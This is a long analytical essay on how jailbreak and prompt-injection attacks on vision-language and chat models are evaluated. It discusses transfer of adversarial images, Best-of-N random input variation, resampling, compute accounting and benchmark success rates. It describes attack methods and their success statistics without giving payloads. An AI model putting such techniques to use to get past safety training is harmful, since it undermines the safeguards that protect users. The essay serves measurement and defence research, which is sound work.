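Liu and Lao cover much of this in two short paragraphs. Their attacker controls the pixels but not the user's question, the system prompt or the weights of the deployed model. It has the weights of two to four open models and never queries the deployed one. Qi and colleagues also use single pictures at 16/255, but their attacker writes the harmful request too. Liu and Lao's picture has to work with an innocent question from someone else, which is a harder task.

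A model's name may not be enough to identify the surrogate. Qi and colleagues built their LLaVA on a Llama 2 chat model and, contrary to the usual recipe, left the language model's weights unchanged to preserve its safety training. Anyone who downloaded the standard LLaVA to repeat their transfer tests would be using a different surrogate.

Athalye and colleagues think a compelling threat model should at least tell the attacker the architecture and training algorithm and allow queries. This is good advice for people proposing a defence, who might be tempted to assume an ignorant attacker. People proposing an attack are tempted to understate the access it needs, because an attack that needs less access looks more impressive. If they attack a commercial model, they may not know its architecture or preprocessing, but they can say so and describe what they guessed.

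### Two attackers called "black-box"

"Black-box" covers two different kinds of attacker. A query attacker sends an input to the target, looks at the output, changes the input and tries again. A transfer attacker computes the input on surrogate models and contacts the target only for the final attempt. The 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy partly recognises this difference, with one section on black-box attacks and another on transferability.

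The query attacker and the transfer attacker fail for different reasons. A provider that blocks accounts after a few suspicious uploads may stop the query attacker, but the transfer attacker uploads only once, with a finished image. The transfer attacker instead has to find a surrogate that resembles the target. The query attacker depends heavily on the type of output the model returns. Probabilities can show that a tiny change helped slightly even when the model's answer stayed the same. If the model returns only text, most tiny changes produce no visible progress, and a sampled reply may differ from the last one purely by chance.

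A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack should do at least as well on the same model under the same budget. Athalye and colleagues used this to check a defence called thermometer encoding, which converts each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. The classifier kept 80% accuracy under the inventors' white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial images made to attack another model. The white-box attack was evidently flawed, and a better one reduced accuracy to 30%. A paper on chat models that reports both kinds of attack can run the same check.

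Readers should also check that the experiment matches the stated access. Liu and Lao's attacker has no access to the deployed model, but all 6,615 of their comparisons use targets that also served as surrogates. The share of replies that changed rose from 50.0% with two surrogates to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four, and they conclude that more surrogates disrupt a wider range of models. But each group of surrogates was also the group of targets, so adding surrogates also added targets. BLIP-2 was in every group and its replies never changed, while the other models' replies changed nearly every time. The averages would therefore have been near one half, two thirds and three quarters even if the extra surrogates made no difference. Testing all the pictures on the same targets would have avoided this problem.

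### How well jailbreaks transfer between open models

The main evidence that access decides the result comes from *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024). They attacked and tested more than 40 open models, mostly from Prismatic, a family whose models vary in vision encoder, language model and training data, which let them study which shared features make a jailbreak transfer.

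They computed each picture *x′* to make every model *m* in a group *M* likely to give a harmful reply *r* to each of *N* requests *q*:

$$L(x') = -\sum_{m \in M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_m(r_n \mid q_n, x')$$

A group could consist of one model or several. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, rated replies from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and helpful to someone with bad intentions), and the ratings were rescaled to 0% to 100%. A score of 50% could mean that half the replies were fully harmful and half were safe, or that every reply was in the middle, so these percentages are not attack success rates.

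Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 models one at a time with adversarial pictures and jailbroke every one in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training. The pictures had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. They then made one picture for each of three groups of eight models. Each picture jailbroke all eight models in its group, on requests not used to make it, but no models outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

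They found transfer only when they looked at models that were almost the same:

| Relation of the target to the attacked model | Score on the target |
|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | About 87.5% |
| Same starting point, with extra training data | 40–60%, up from about 15% |
| Same model, after three passes through the training data instead of one | About 40%, compared with about 30% for no attack |
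| Same starting point, trained in two stages instead of one | No transfer |

They could improve on this by attacking eight models closely related to the target at once, which brought most targets close to the highest score. The model trained in two stages was again the exception, and even this attack had no effect on it.

A small network called the connector passes the vision encoder's output to the language model. One-stage training adjusts the connector and the language model together, while two-stage training first adjusts the connector alone. Schaeffer and colleagues see this first stage as equivalent to starting with a different connector, and infer from the two-stage result that how visual information enters the language model plays a critical part in transfer.

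None of these attackers has the target's weights, so "black-box" would apply equally to an attack that did not transfer and one that transferred at close to the maximum rate. The attackers differ in how closely their surrogates are related to the target. This probably matters in practice when a company trains an open model further and keeps its own version private, because attackers can still download the original. The test on later versions of the same model suggests that the risk falls as the company trains its version for longer.

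Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to find transferable jailbreaks despite serious efforts, but they don't claim that none exist, and they acknowledge that a more sophisticated search might have changed the result. The models they tested are fairly small and now old, and all of them join a separate vision encoder to a language model. The results may not apply to a model like the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which has no encoder.

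### Does too much freedom prevent transfer?

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that a picture gives the search too many degrees of freedom. If very many pictures jailbreak the attacked model, the search may well find one that exploits a quirk of that model alone. They compare their attack with GCG, a text attack whose inventors computed it on open models and reported that it also worked on commercial ones. GCG chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of at most 160,000, which allows roughly 10¹⁰⁰ texts. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels has roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. This freedom would also explain why eight models were as easy to jailbreak as one.

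Their appendix describes pictures that start from random noise or a photograph and mentions no norm limit. (The "epsilon" of 0.0001 it gives is a setting of Adam, the search algorithm, not a perturbation budget.) The conjecture is therefore about unconstrained pictures, and they didn't test whether a limit would help.

A norm limit would still leave far more possible pictures than the number of texts GCG can choose from, about 10¹²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ at 16/255 and 10³⁷⁵⁰⁰⁰ at 1/255. If a limit does help transfer, the smaller number of possible pictures probably isn't the whole reason. Staying close to a photograph that every model handles normally might matter more.

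Qi and colleagues' transfer results offer a rough test. They made pictures on each of three models under four budgets and tried them on the other two. The percentages are shares of replies to the toxic text openings that a classifier flagged for at least one kind of toxicity:

| Surrogate → target | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 → InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 57.5% | 55.1% | 56.5% | 50.7% |
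| MiniGPT-4 → LLaVA | 9.2% | 17.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| InstructBLIP → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 49.5% | 52.4% | 41.2% |
| InstructBLIP → LLaVA | 9.2% | 20.6% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 30.8% | 31.5% |
| LLaVA → InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 35.5% | 46.5% |

The unconstrained picture did worse than the 16/255 picture in four of the six pairs, which fits the conjecture. In the other two pairs it did better, and from LLaVA to InstructBLIP it was the only picture with a clear effect. The unconstrained pictures also started from noise and the others from a panda, though the starting picture made no difference in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments. This is weak support, because there was only one picture per surrogate and budget. Repeating Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment under several limits around one photograph would be more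 convincing.

The table also shows more transfer than Schaeffer and colleagues found, at least from MiniGPT-4 to InstructBLIP. The two models have the same kind of vision encoder and closely related language models, but sharing such parts didn't help attacks transfer in the Prismatic tests. The different outcome measures may explain some of the gap, since it is probably easier to make a model continue a toxic text in a toxic way than to make it give useful help with a crime. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that Qi and colleagues' pictures made other models more toxic, but don't regard this as a fully transferred jailbreak.

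### Reports of successful transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues examine one of the reported cases of jailbreaks that transfer, a 2024 paper by Niu and colleagues. Niu and colleagues computed pictures on three versions of MiniGPT-4 and reported success on four other open models. They counted any reply without a set refusal phrase as a success and gave no success rates for ordinary pictures. Their rate of about 25% on the original LLaVA is roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues' models scored without any attack. Schaeffer and colleagues also took the prompt from an example meant to show strong transfer and sent it to LLaVA without a picture, and the reply was almost the same. Some of the pictures may have transferred, but without a baseline on each target there is little reason to think so.

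Transfer seems to be easier when the attacker only wants the model to misreport what a picture shows. Schaeffer and colleagues' survey of earlier work marks four papers as showing transfer. Two of them aimed at least partly at wrong labels, and a third aimed at a chosen output. The survey's entries for jailbreaks are mostly negative or mixed. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* also used transfer to make commercial models describe a picture of the attacker's choice. This may be because many models have similar vision encoders. Fooling the encoder may be enough to change a description, while a jailbreak also has to make the language model comply. A paper that reports transfer to a commercial model should therefore say what the attack made the model do.

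HADES, which puts harmful instructions into pictures as text, is not clear evidence that perturbations transfer to commercial models. Liu and Lao cite success rates of 90.3% on LLaVA-1.5 and 71.6% on Gemini Pro Vision, an early commercial model from Google, but any model that can read may follow written instructions, and an attacker needs no surrogate to write them. To measure how well the perturbation transfers, researchers would have to test the pictures on the commercial model with and without the perturbation.

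Liu and Lao tested one commercial model, GPT-4o, with a single upload. The model transcribed the code correctly and didn't produce the attacker's web address. They consider the result suggestive at most and propose a systematic study of several commercial models. Until someone repeats Schaeffer and colleagues' design on recent models, it seems reasonable to expect jailbreaks that rely on faint noise to transfer poorly, and to be much less confident about other attacks.

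### Choosing a budget after seeing the target's replies

In the main text, Qi and colleagues show only one transfer result for each pair of models, the highest across the four budgets. They say so in the caption and print the full results in an appendix, so a reader can see how much reporting only the highest changes the results.

A transfer attacker couldn't have made that choice, which means using the 16/255 picture to transfer from LLaVA to MiniGPT-4 and the unconstrained one to transfer from LLaVA to InstructBLIP. To know which picture to use on each target, the attacker would have to send all four to both targets, with a reasonable number of prompts, and score the replies. This requires query access, even though the attacker never uses the replies to adjust a pixel.

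An attacker without feedback could pick the budget that worked best on the surrogate itself, or the one that transferred best to a third model. Qi and colleagues' published figures are enough to calculate both:

| Surrogate → target | No attack | Budget chosen on the target | Budget chosen on the surrogate | Budget chosen on the third model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 → InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 57.5% |
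| MiniGPT-4 → LLaVA | 9.2% | 17.9% | 11.6% | 17.9% |
| InstructBLIP → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 52.4% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| InstructBLIP → LLaVA | 9.2% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 10.1% |
| LLaVA → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 31.5% |
| LLaVA → InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 46.5% | 34.3% | 33.7% |
| Average gain in percentage points | | 13.9 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Without feedback from the target, more than half of the average gain disappears, and pictures made on LLaVA no longer help. Transfer from MiniGPT-4 to InstructBLIP works with or without that feedback, so that result looks solid. Qi and colleagues write that their attacks consistently increase toxicity on the target, which is true of the six results they selected, but in seven of the full 24 the toxicity rate is lower than with no attack.

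Picking the best result exaggerates success. Suppose four pictures have no effect on average, but their measured rates vary around the baseline by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of the four will on average be about 5 points above the baseline, but a fresh test of that picture would usually show no gain.

The simplest remedy is to fix the budget before querying the target and explain how it was chosen. Researchers who compare several budgets can report all of the results, as Qi and colleagues do in their appendix. They can also use the target's outputs to choose a budget, since a real attacker might do the same. In that case, they should say that the attacker has query access, include the trial runs in the query count and report the success rate on fresh requests.

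The same applies to anything else a team selects using the target's replies, such as the surrogate, the starting photograph or the number of steps. A team may spend months refining its method against one commercial model, then send that model a single picture per request and report that the attacker made no earlier queries. That is accurate for the final run, but the method depends on what the team learned from the target. The team should disclose this and test the attack on a model it didn't use during development.

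## How should attempts, queries and compute be counted?

A team that tries four pictures on a commercial model and reports the best one has made at least four attempts, even if its paper shows only one. Papers count attempts differently, and the counting method can change the success rate more than the attack method does.

### Five counts, and who picks the winner

Suppose an attacker wants a vision-language model to comply with one harmful request. They run a gradient search on an open model from three random starting pictures, taking 5,000 optimisation steps from each, or 15,000 in total. During the search they also send the target 200 queries, each with a trial picture. They then submit four finished pictures to the target and sample ten responses to each, which gives 40 final responses. A paper could call all of this one attack on one request.

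The steps and restarts run on the attacker's computers, so they take computing time but the target's provider never sees them. Search queries cost money and may alert the provider. Each final response is another chance to succeed, possibly by luck. If the attacker would also have accepted a harmful reply to any of the trial pictures, they had 240 chances to succeed instead of 40.

The measured success rate also depends on how the final response is chosen. If the final judge reads all 40 responses, the attack succeeds when any one of them passes. If the attacker's scoring program selects one response for the judge, the attack can fail even though another response would have passed. Real attackers can read every response themselves, but they may be unable to tell working instructions from plausible nonsense, so letting the judge choose can overstate an attack's success.

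### What a success rate estimates

For Chouldechova and colleagues, the rule for counting attempts helps define the probability that a success rate estimates. For a request *P* drawn from the threat model's distribution 𝒟, a model *L* and a success criterion *s*, the one-shot probability is

$$\alpha_{1}=\mathbb{P}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s(L(P);P)=1\big]$$

and the probability of success within *K* responses is

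$$\alpha_{K}=\mathbb{P}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{k=1,\dots,K}s(L(P)_k;P)=1\Big]$$

where *L*(*P*)ₖ is the *k*th response. The maximum is 1 if at least one response succeeds. Testing more requests makes the estimate of either probability more precise, but it never turns one into the other.

One paper sets two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it must make sense to compare the underlying probabilities of success. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, which means that each success rate must accurately measure its underlying probability.

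Their main example of such a comparison comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues on text jailbreaks of Llama 2 13B Chat. The paper's method, Generation Exploitation, varies the decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the best response, and a judge then decided whether it was harmful. For the comparison method, GCG, they ran 500 optimisation steps and sampled one response to the final text. The reported success rates were 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG.

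If every request had the same chance of success per response, a 0.56% chance would be enough to reach a success rate of 0.89 in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 tries, using 392 of the 500 texts it produced during its run.

They also repeated the sampling themselves, with 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time under almost all settings, so GCG might well have done better if each method had been allowed only one attempt. But the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At higher temperatures, the chance of success per response fell for many requests, but more requests went from practically no chance to a small one. With 49 tries, even a 2% chance per response gives a 63%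 chance of at least one success.

The success rate fell only modestly when the scorer picked the winner instead of the judge. But Huang and colleagues had trained both models in the same way on similar data, so the two probably agreed more than an attacker's scorer and an independent judge would.

Readers often can't tell from a measure's name how a paper calculated it. "Top-1" can mean the percentage of requests for which at least one prompt template works, or the success rate of the single best template across all requests. If there are two templates and each works only on a different half of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second 50%.

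### Asking the plain question fifty times

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether elaborate jailbreaks beat repeatedly sampling responses to the original request. They took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which had counted success within about 50 attempts, and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat. When they sampled 50 responses per request at temperature 2.0, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had reached 88% (± 4 points), and most of the others were below 60%.

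The two experiments used different judges, so the result doesn't prove that resampling matches the best jailbreak. But it means we can learn little about a method from its success rate over 50 attempts until we know what 50 plain requests would achieve.

The 83% is also less alarming than it looks, because some of the requests are not clearly harmful. One is for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues consider two clearly harmless and only one a request that the model would clearly violate the relevant policy by answering. In the earlier comparison, single, unaltered requests already succeeded 31% of the time on this model.

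Judge errors affect the result as well. If a judge correctly flags a share TPR of the harmful responses and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, the expected one-shot rate is

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR})=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% for the first model and 46% for the second. This happens, for instance, if the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second.

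Repeated attempts make a judge's false alarms much more serious. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) checked several judges against 2,000 hand-labelled responses. One of the best, from the HarmBench benchmark, wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless responses. If these errors were independent, the judge would flag at least one of 50 harmless responses 87% of the time. The errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower that figure, but people should still check the responses that the judge flags as successful attacks.

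### The formula and its limits

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Qi and colleagues' model complied with 26.2% of the requests for identity attacks when the picture was an ordinary panda. This is an average over 13 requests with ten responses each (34 successes in 130 responses), so it doesn't determine how many of the requests would succeed within ten tries. If every request had a 26.2% chance of success on each independent try, each would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If the model instead always complied with three requests, complied with a fourth 40% of the time, and never complied with the other nine, the average would still be 26.2%, but only about four of the 13 requests, or 31%, would succeed within ten tries.

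The formula always errs in this direction when requests differ. With a separate probability *pᵢ* for each of *n* requests and an average of *p̄*,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^k$$

Extra tries do nothing for requests that have already succeeded or will never succeed. For *k* > 1, the two sides are equal only if all requests have the same probability of success.

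If attempts are not independent, the actual success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same response each time, so repeating an input hardly helps. An attacker who learns from failures may do better. For example, if the first attempt always fails but always reveals how to make the second one work, *p* is zero for the first attempt, yet success within two attempts is 100%.

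### One, ten and a hundred prompt injections

AI companies now publish success rates for several numbers of attempts, mostly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for someone else. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, the reported rates are 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

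These figures probably describe attacks on a model that uses tools, although VentureBeat presents them as results for coding. The same article later gives 4.7% as the model's score on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes all three figures to a Gray Swan benchmark. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model lists the Gray Swan benchmark under tool use and gives coding a separate heading.

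A simple mixture reproduces the three rates almost exactly. Suppose 37% of the attack goals are out of reach and each of the others has a 7.5% chance of success per attempt. The rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would then be 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, and no number of attempts would raise the rate above 63%. If the 37% instead had a 0.05% chance per attempt, the first three rates would barely change, to 4.7%, 34.3% and 64.8%, but the rate after 1,000 attempts would be 78%. Three measured rates are therefore a poor basis for predicting the rate after many more attempts.

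The 2026 system cards still report results this way. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates tool use, coding, computer use and browser use. According to VentureBeat, the attacks on coding failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

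Both percentages would fit a test with only 14 goals, of which the attacks achieved 11 and 8. If the test was that small, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 52% to 92% and from 33% to 79%. The safeguards may well help, but the size of their effect would be very uncertain.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives attack success rates for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%, and the best model from another company had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. Opus 4.5 was tested on a different benchmark, so its rate of 33.6% within ten attempts can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0% within 15 to measure progress.

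The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of those that matter, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

Writers can easily omit the number of attempts when they repeat a result. VentureBeat's article on Opus 4.5 gives success rates of 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% for GPT-4o "with sufficient attempts". *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports the same two figures for 10,000 attempts. The article credits them to a different paper.

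VentureBeat usefully points out that the relevant success rate depends on the attacker. A phishing campaign tries millions of people once each, so its expected harm is the success rate for a single attempt multiplied by the number of people targeted. A state might try thousands of variations on a single target, so what matters is its chance of success within a few thousand attempts.

### Best-of-N with pictures and speech

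Hughes and colleagues make random changes to a harmful request, send it to the model and repeat until a response succeeds or they reach a limit of *N* inputs. Each input normally gets one response. For images, they write the request as text and vary the font, colour, size, position and background. For audio, they start with recordings of people reading the request aloud, vary the speed, pitch and volume, and add noise, speech or music. They used 159 requests. A person checked every response that the automatic judge flagged.

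These are the shares of requests that succeeded within 7,200 inputs:

| Model | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | no audio input |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88% | no audio input |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46% | 71% |
| DiVA | not tested | 87% |

The models are old, and newer ones may do much better. Hughes and colleagues give more figures for text. A single plain request worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.6% of the time. With random changes, the success rate was 41% within 100 inputs and 78% within 10,000. A paper could honestly report any of these three numbers.

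They also sent unaltered requests 500 times as a baseline. With audio, Best-of-N succeeded three times as often as this baseline on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so altering the recordings helped more than repetition alone. With images, the baseline never worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the paper reports a 56% success rate for Best-of-N within 500 inputs. That is inconsistent with a rate of 33% within 7,200 inputs, because success within *k* attempts cannot fall as *k* grows.

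Hughes and colleagues found that the success rates approximately follow a power law,

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. With *b* = 0.3, ten times as many inputs would raise a success rate of 30% to 55%, and a hundred times as many would raise it to 74%. They fitted the curve to the first 1,000 inputs and used it to predict the final rate. The average error was 6.3 percentage points for images and 2.5 for audio, which is good enough for rough planning.

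*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the relationship is a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that success rises faster, at an exponential rate, once *N* is large. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the limited number of requests in the datasets, which makes sense because once only a handful of the 159 requests remain, the rest of the curve depends on how hard those few are.

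Hughes and colleagues' method of drawing the curves may also have distorted them. To estimate success at smaller values of *N*, they shuffled the attempts on each request and recorded where the success fell. Their description suggests that each run stopped at its first success. If a run succeeded on attempt 100, shuffling is equally likely to put that success anywhere from 1 to 100, so on average it comes far too early. For a request with a true 1% chance of success per attempt, the expected estimate for ten attempts would be about 27% instead of 10%. Curves that start too high also rise too slowly, which may be why the forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final rates.

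A team can avoid this by fixing the number of responses in advance and continuing after a success. If *c* of *n* responses to a request succeed, the share of all possible groups of *k* responses with at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With two successes in 50 responses, this gives 36% for *k* = 10. Averaging over requests gives an unbiased estimate for every *k* up to *n* from a single experiment, if the responses to each request are independent.

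### New inputs or new responses?

Hughes and colleagues resampled their successful inputs 100 times at temperature 1. On average, the images worked again only 25% of the time and the recordings 15%. An image reported as a jailbreak may therefore fail three times out of four when someone else tries it.

Such weak winners are to be expected when each input gets one response. Let *N* be the number of inputs and *M* the number of responses to each. If the chance of success *p* varies from input to input, the probability of at least one success on a given request is

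$$1-\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^M\big]\Big)^N$$

Suppose one input in ten has a 50% chance of working on each response and the rest never work. Trying ten inputs once each succeeds about 40% of the time, but trying one input ten times succeeds only about 10% of the time, because 90% of inputs never work. For a fixed number of responses in this model, trying new inputs is never worse on average than repeating one.

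*Escaping Alignment* nevertheless finds that sampling more than one response per input can make better use of compute, probably because several responses can share the computation needed to read a long prompt or an image. A paper should give the number of inputs and the number of responses per input, since "100 attempts" could mean 100 pictures or ten responses to each of ten pictures. The distinction matters even more for a planted picture, because the attacker may get to plant only one, while thousands of people each give it another chance to work.

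### Compute as a common budget

Attempts are hard to compare when one attack tries many random images and another takes 5,000 gradient steps to make a single image. Boreiko and colleagues compared different kinds of attack by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations a computer performs. They tested five text attacks on ten open models with 300 requests and plotted success against total FLOPs.

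According to *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), a compute total should include what the target model uses to generate responses, evaluate candidates and, if the attack needs them, calculate gradients. It should also include the compute used by any second model that writes the attacks and any judge that reads each response to decide when to stop.

Running a language model takes roughly two FLOPs per parameter for each token, and calculating a gradient for the input about doubles that. For a model with 8 billion parameters, an image attack that processes 500 tokens per step uses about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs over 5,000 steps. A query with 500 tokens of input and 200 of output uses about 1.1 × 10¹³, so finding the image takes as much compute as roughly 7,000 queries. If the image is universal and works with 100 requests, that is about 70 queries per request. An attack that reuses an old image may appear to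 take almost no compute unless the paper counts the original search and says how many requests the image was used for.

The stopping rule also affects the comparison. Each attack in Boreiko and colleagues' study has its own rule, so some curves end much earlier than others. A curve that ends early doesn't show what the attack could have achieved with the remaining budget. One of the attacks, BEAST, originally stopped after one minute. Boreiko and colleagues let it run longer because that limit would have made its results depend on the hardware.

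Boreiko and colleagues' test of two defences shows why success rates should be reported with compute. Both defences reject text that looks unnatural. One measures this with simple statistics about pairs of tokens, and the other with the target language model itself. When adapted to each defence, the strongest attack succeeded on 62% of 50 requests against both, but the median compute was 5.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs against the first and 2.34 × 10¹⁷ against the second. With a compute budget between those two figures, the second defence would have looked much stronger. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this would be a false sense of robustness, because the attack still works for anyone who can use 4.5 times as much compute. A defender might reasonably see some value in requiring that extra compute, even though it doesn't stop the attack.

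FLOPs are a poor measure of what limits someone attacking a commercial model. The attacker pays by the token and may lose their account after a few suspicious requests, while the provider supplies the computing power. Outsiders often don't know the model's size, so they can't calculate the FLOPs. The number of queries and their price are more useful measures for these attacks. For example, Hughes and colleagues report that using 100 text inputs for each request on GPT-4o cost $9 and gave a 50% success rate.

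The total should also include queries made before the main attack. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a prefix, which is text or speech placed before every request. For some models, they had GPT-4o refine prefixes for up to 30 rounds and tested each prefix on four requests, so one search could take 120 queries to the target. They report that prefixes made Best-of-N up to 250 times more efficient with audio, but that ratio is based only on the number of inputs in the main attack. A search of 120 queries would add less than one query per request when spread over 159 requests, so the omission may matter little here, though it would matter a great deal if each request needed its own prefix.

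### Curves, baselines and failures

The most informative way to report repeated attempts is a curve of the success rate within *k* attempts, starting at *k* = 1. Readers can then find the success rate that fits their threat model and compare papers at the same *k*. The paper should say whether an attempt is a new input or another response to the same input.

The curve also needs confidence intervals. The success rate is an average over requests, so the simplest method is to resample the requests with replacement many times and recalculate the whole curve each time. Collecting more responses per request doesn't make up for having few requests. If 60 of 100 requests succeed within 50 attempts, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, even though the team collected 5,000 responses. Hughes and colleagues computed their error bars by reshuffling attempts on the same 159 requests,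 so the bars leave out the uncertainty from the choice of requests. For the 56% success rate on GPT-4o with images, that uncertainty is about 8 points either way.

Reports should plot a simple baseline next to the attack's curve, using the same number of attempts, temperature and judge. The baseline could be the unmodified picture with the same request for an image attack, or the clean recording for a speech attack. If the attack uses much more compute than the baseline, a second comparison at equal compute helps. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) matches compute separately for each input. If its method uses as much compute as nine ordinary responses, it gives the baseline nine responses and counts the best.

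Equal-attempt baselines can also show which part of a method accounts for its success. In the PAIR attack, one language model writes a jailbreak prompt and refines it after each failure. *LIAR* (2024) attributes most of PAIR's success to the number of initial prompts sampled, not to the refinement. Comparing PAIR with a single plain request would have made the whole gain appear to come from the full method.

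Many papers measure efficiency by the median number of queries, but often only for the requests that succeeded. Suppose two attacks are limited to 100 queries per request. Attack A succeeds on 30 of 100 requests after five queries and on another 60 after 50 queries. Attack B succeeds on the same 30 requests after five queries and fails on the rest. Among successes, the median is 50 queries for A and five for B, so B appears ten times more efficient even though A does at least as well on every request. If failures count as more than 100 queries, the median is 50 for A and over 100 for B.

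## Which reporting rules from image-classifier research carry over?

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 checklist for people who test defences of image classifiers. For each item, they knew of several faulty evaluations whose flaws it would have exposed. Most items are about searching hard for an attack and describing the search honestly, and these apply to chat models almost unchanged. Others need adapting because they assume that a model gives the same picture the same label every time. The original justification for everyone using the same small epsilon does not carry over to chat models.

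### Rules that carry over

A paper should state its threat model before its results. Otherwise a team could choose the limits after seeing which ones make its method look good. The checklist also requires the threat model to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, but it must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each picture is acceptable if the attacker knows its distribution, but a fixed random vector added to every output isn't, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. A secret system prompt probably isn't acceptable either, since users have often persuaded chat models to repeat theirs.

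Researchers should test a defence within the limits claimed for it. If a defence is claimed only to withstand changes of up to 4/255 to a photograph, a successful attack with a picture of written instructions doesn't refute that claim, though it would refute a claim to stop image jailbreaks in general. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) repeats Carlini's criticism of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing classifiers under threat models they hadn't been trained for and with excessively large perturbations. Hossain and Imteaj's results for Sim-CLIP+ at 16/255 and 128/255 would be easier to interpret next to a result at 4/255, the limit used in training.

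The checklist includes the model's accuracy when nobody is attacking it, because a defence that ruins ordinary performance may be useless. Papers on chat models should report two such figures: how often the model complies with harmful requests that come with an ordinary picture, and how often it still answers harmless requests with the defence switched on. The second figure matters because, as Rando and colleagues point out, a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe but has no value.

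In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, a benchmark of image jailbreaks, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) show why the second figure matters. They tested filters on GPT-4o against several attacks, including MML, which disguises the request with a kind of encryption. A filter called QGuard cut MML's success rate from 56.60% to 0.13%, but it cut the rate for CS-DJ, an attack that disturbs the model's attention, only from 23.00% to 18.67%. QGuard may have detected the harm in the MML requests, or it may block anything that looks encrypted. Its refusal rate on harmless requests in the same disguise would help settle which, but the comparison of filters gives only attack success rates.

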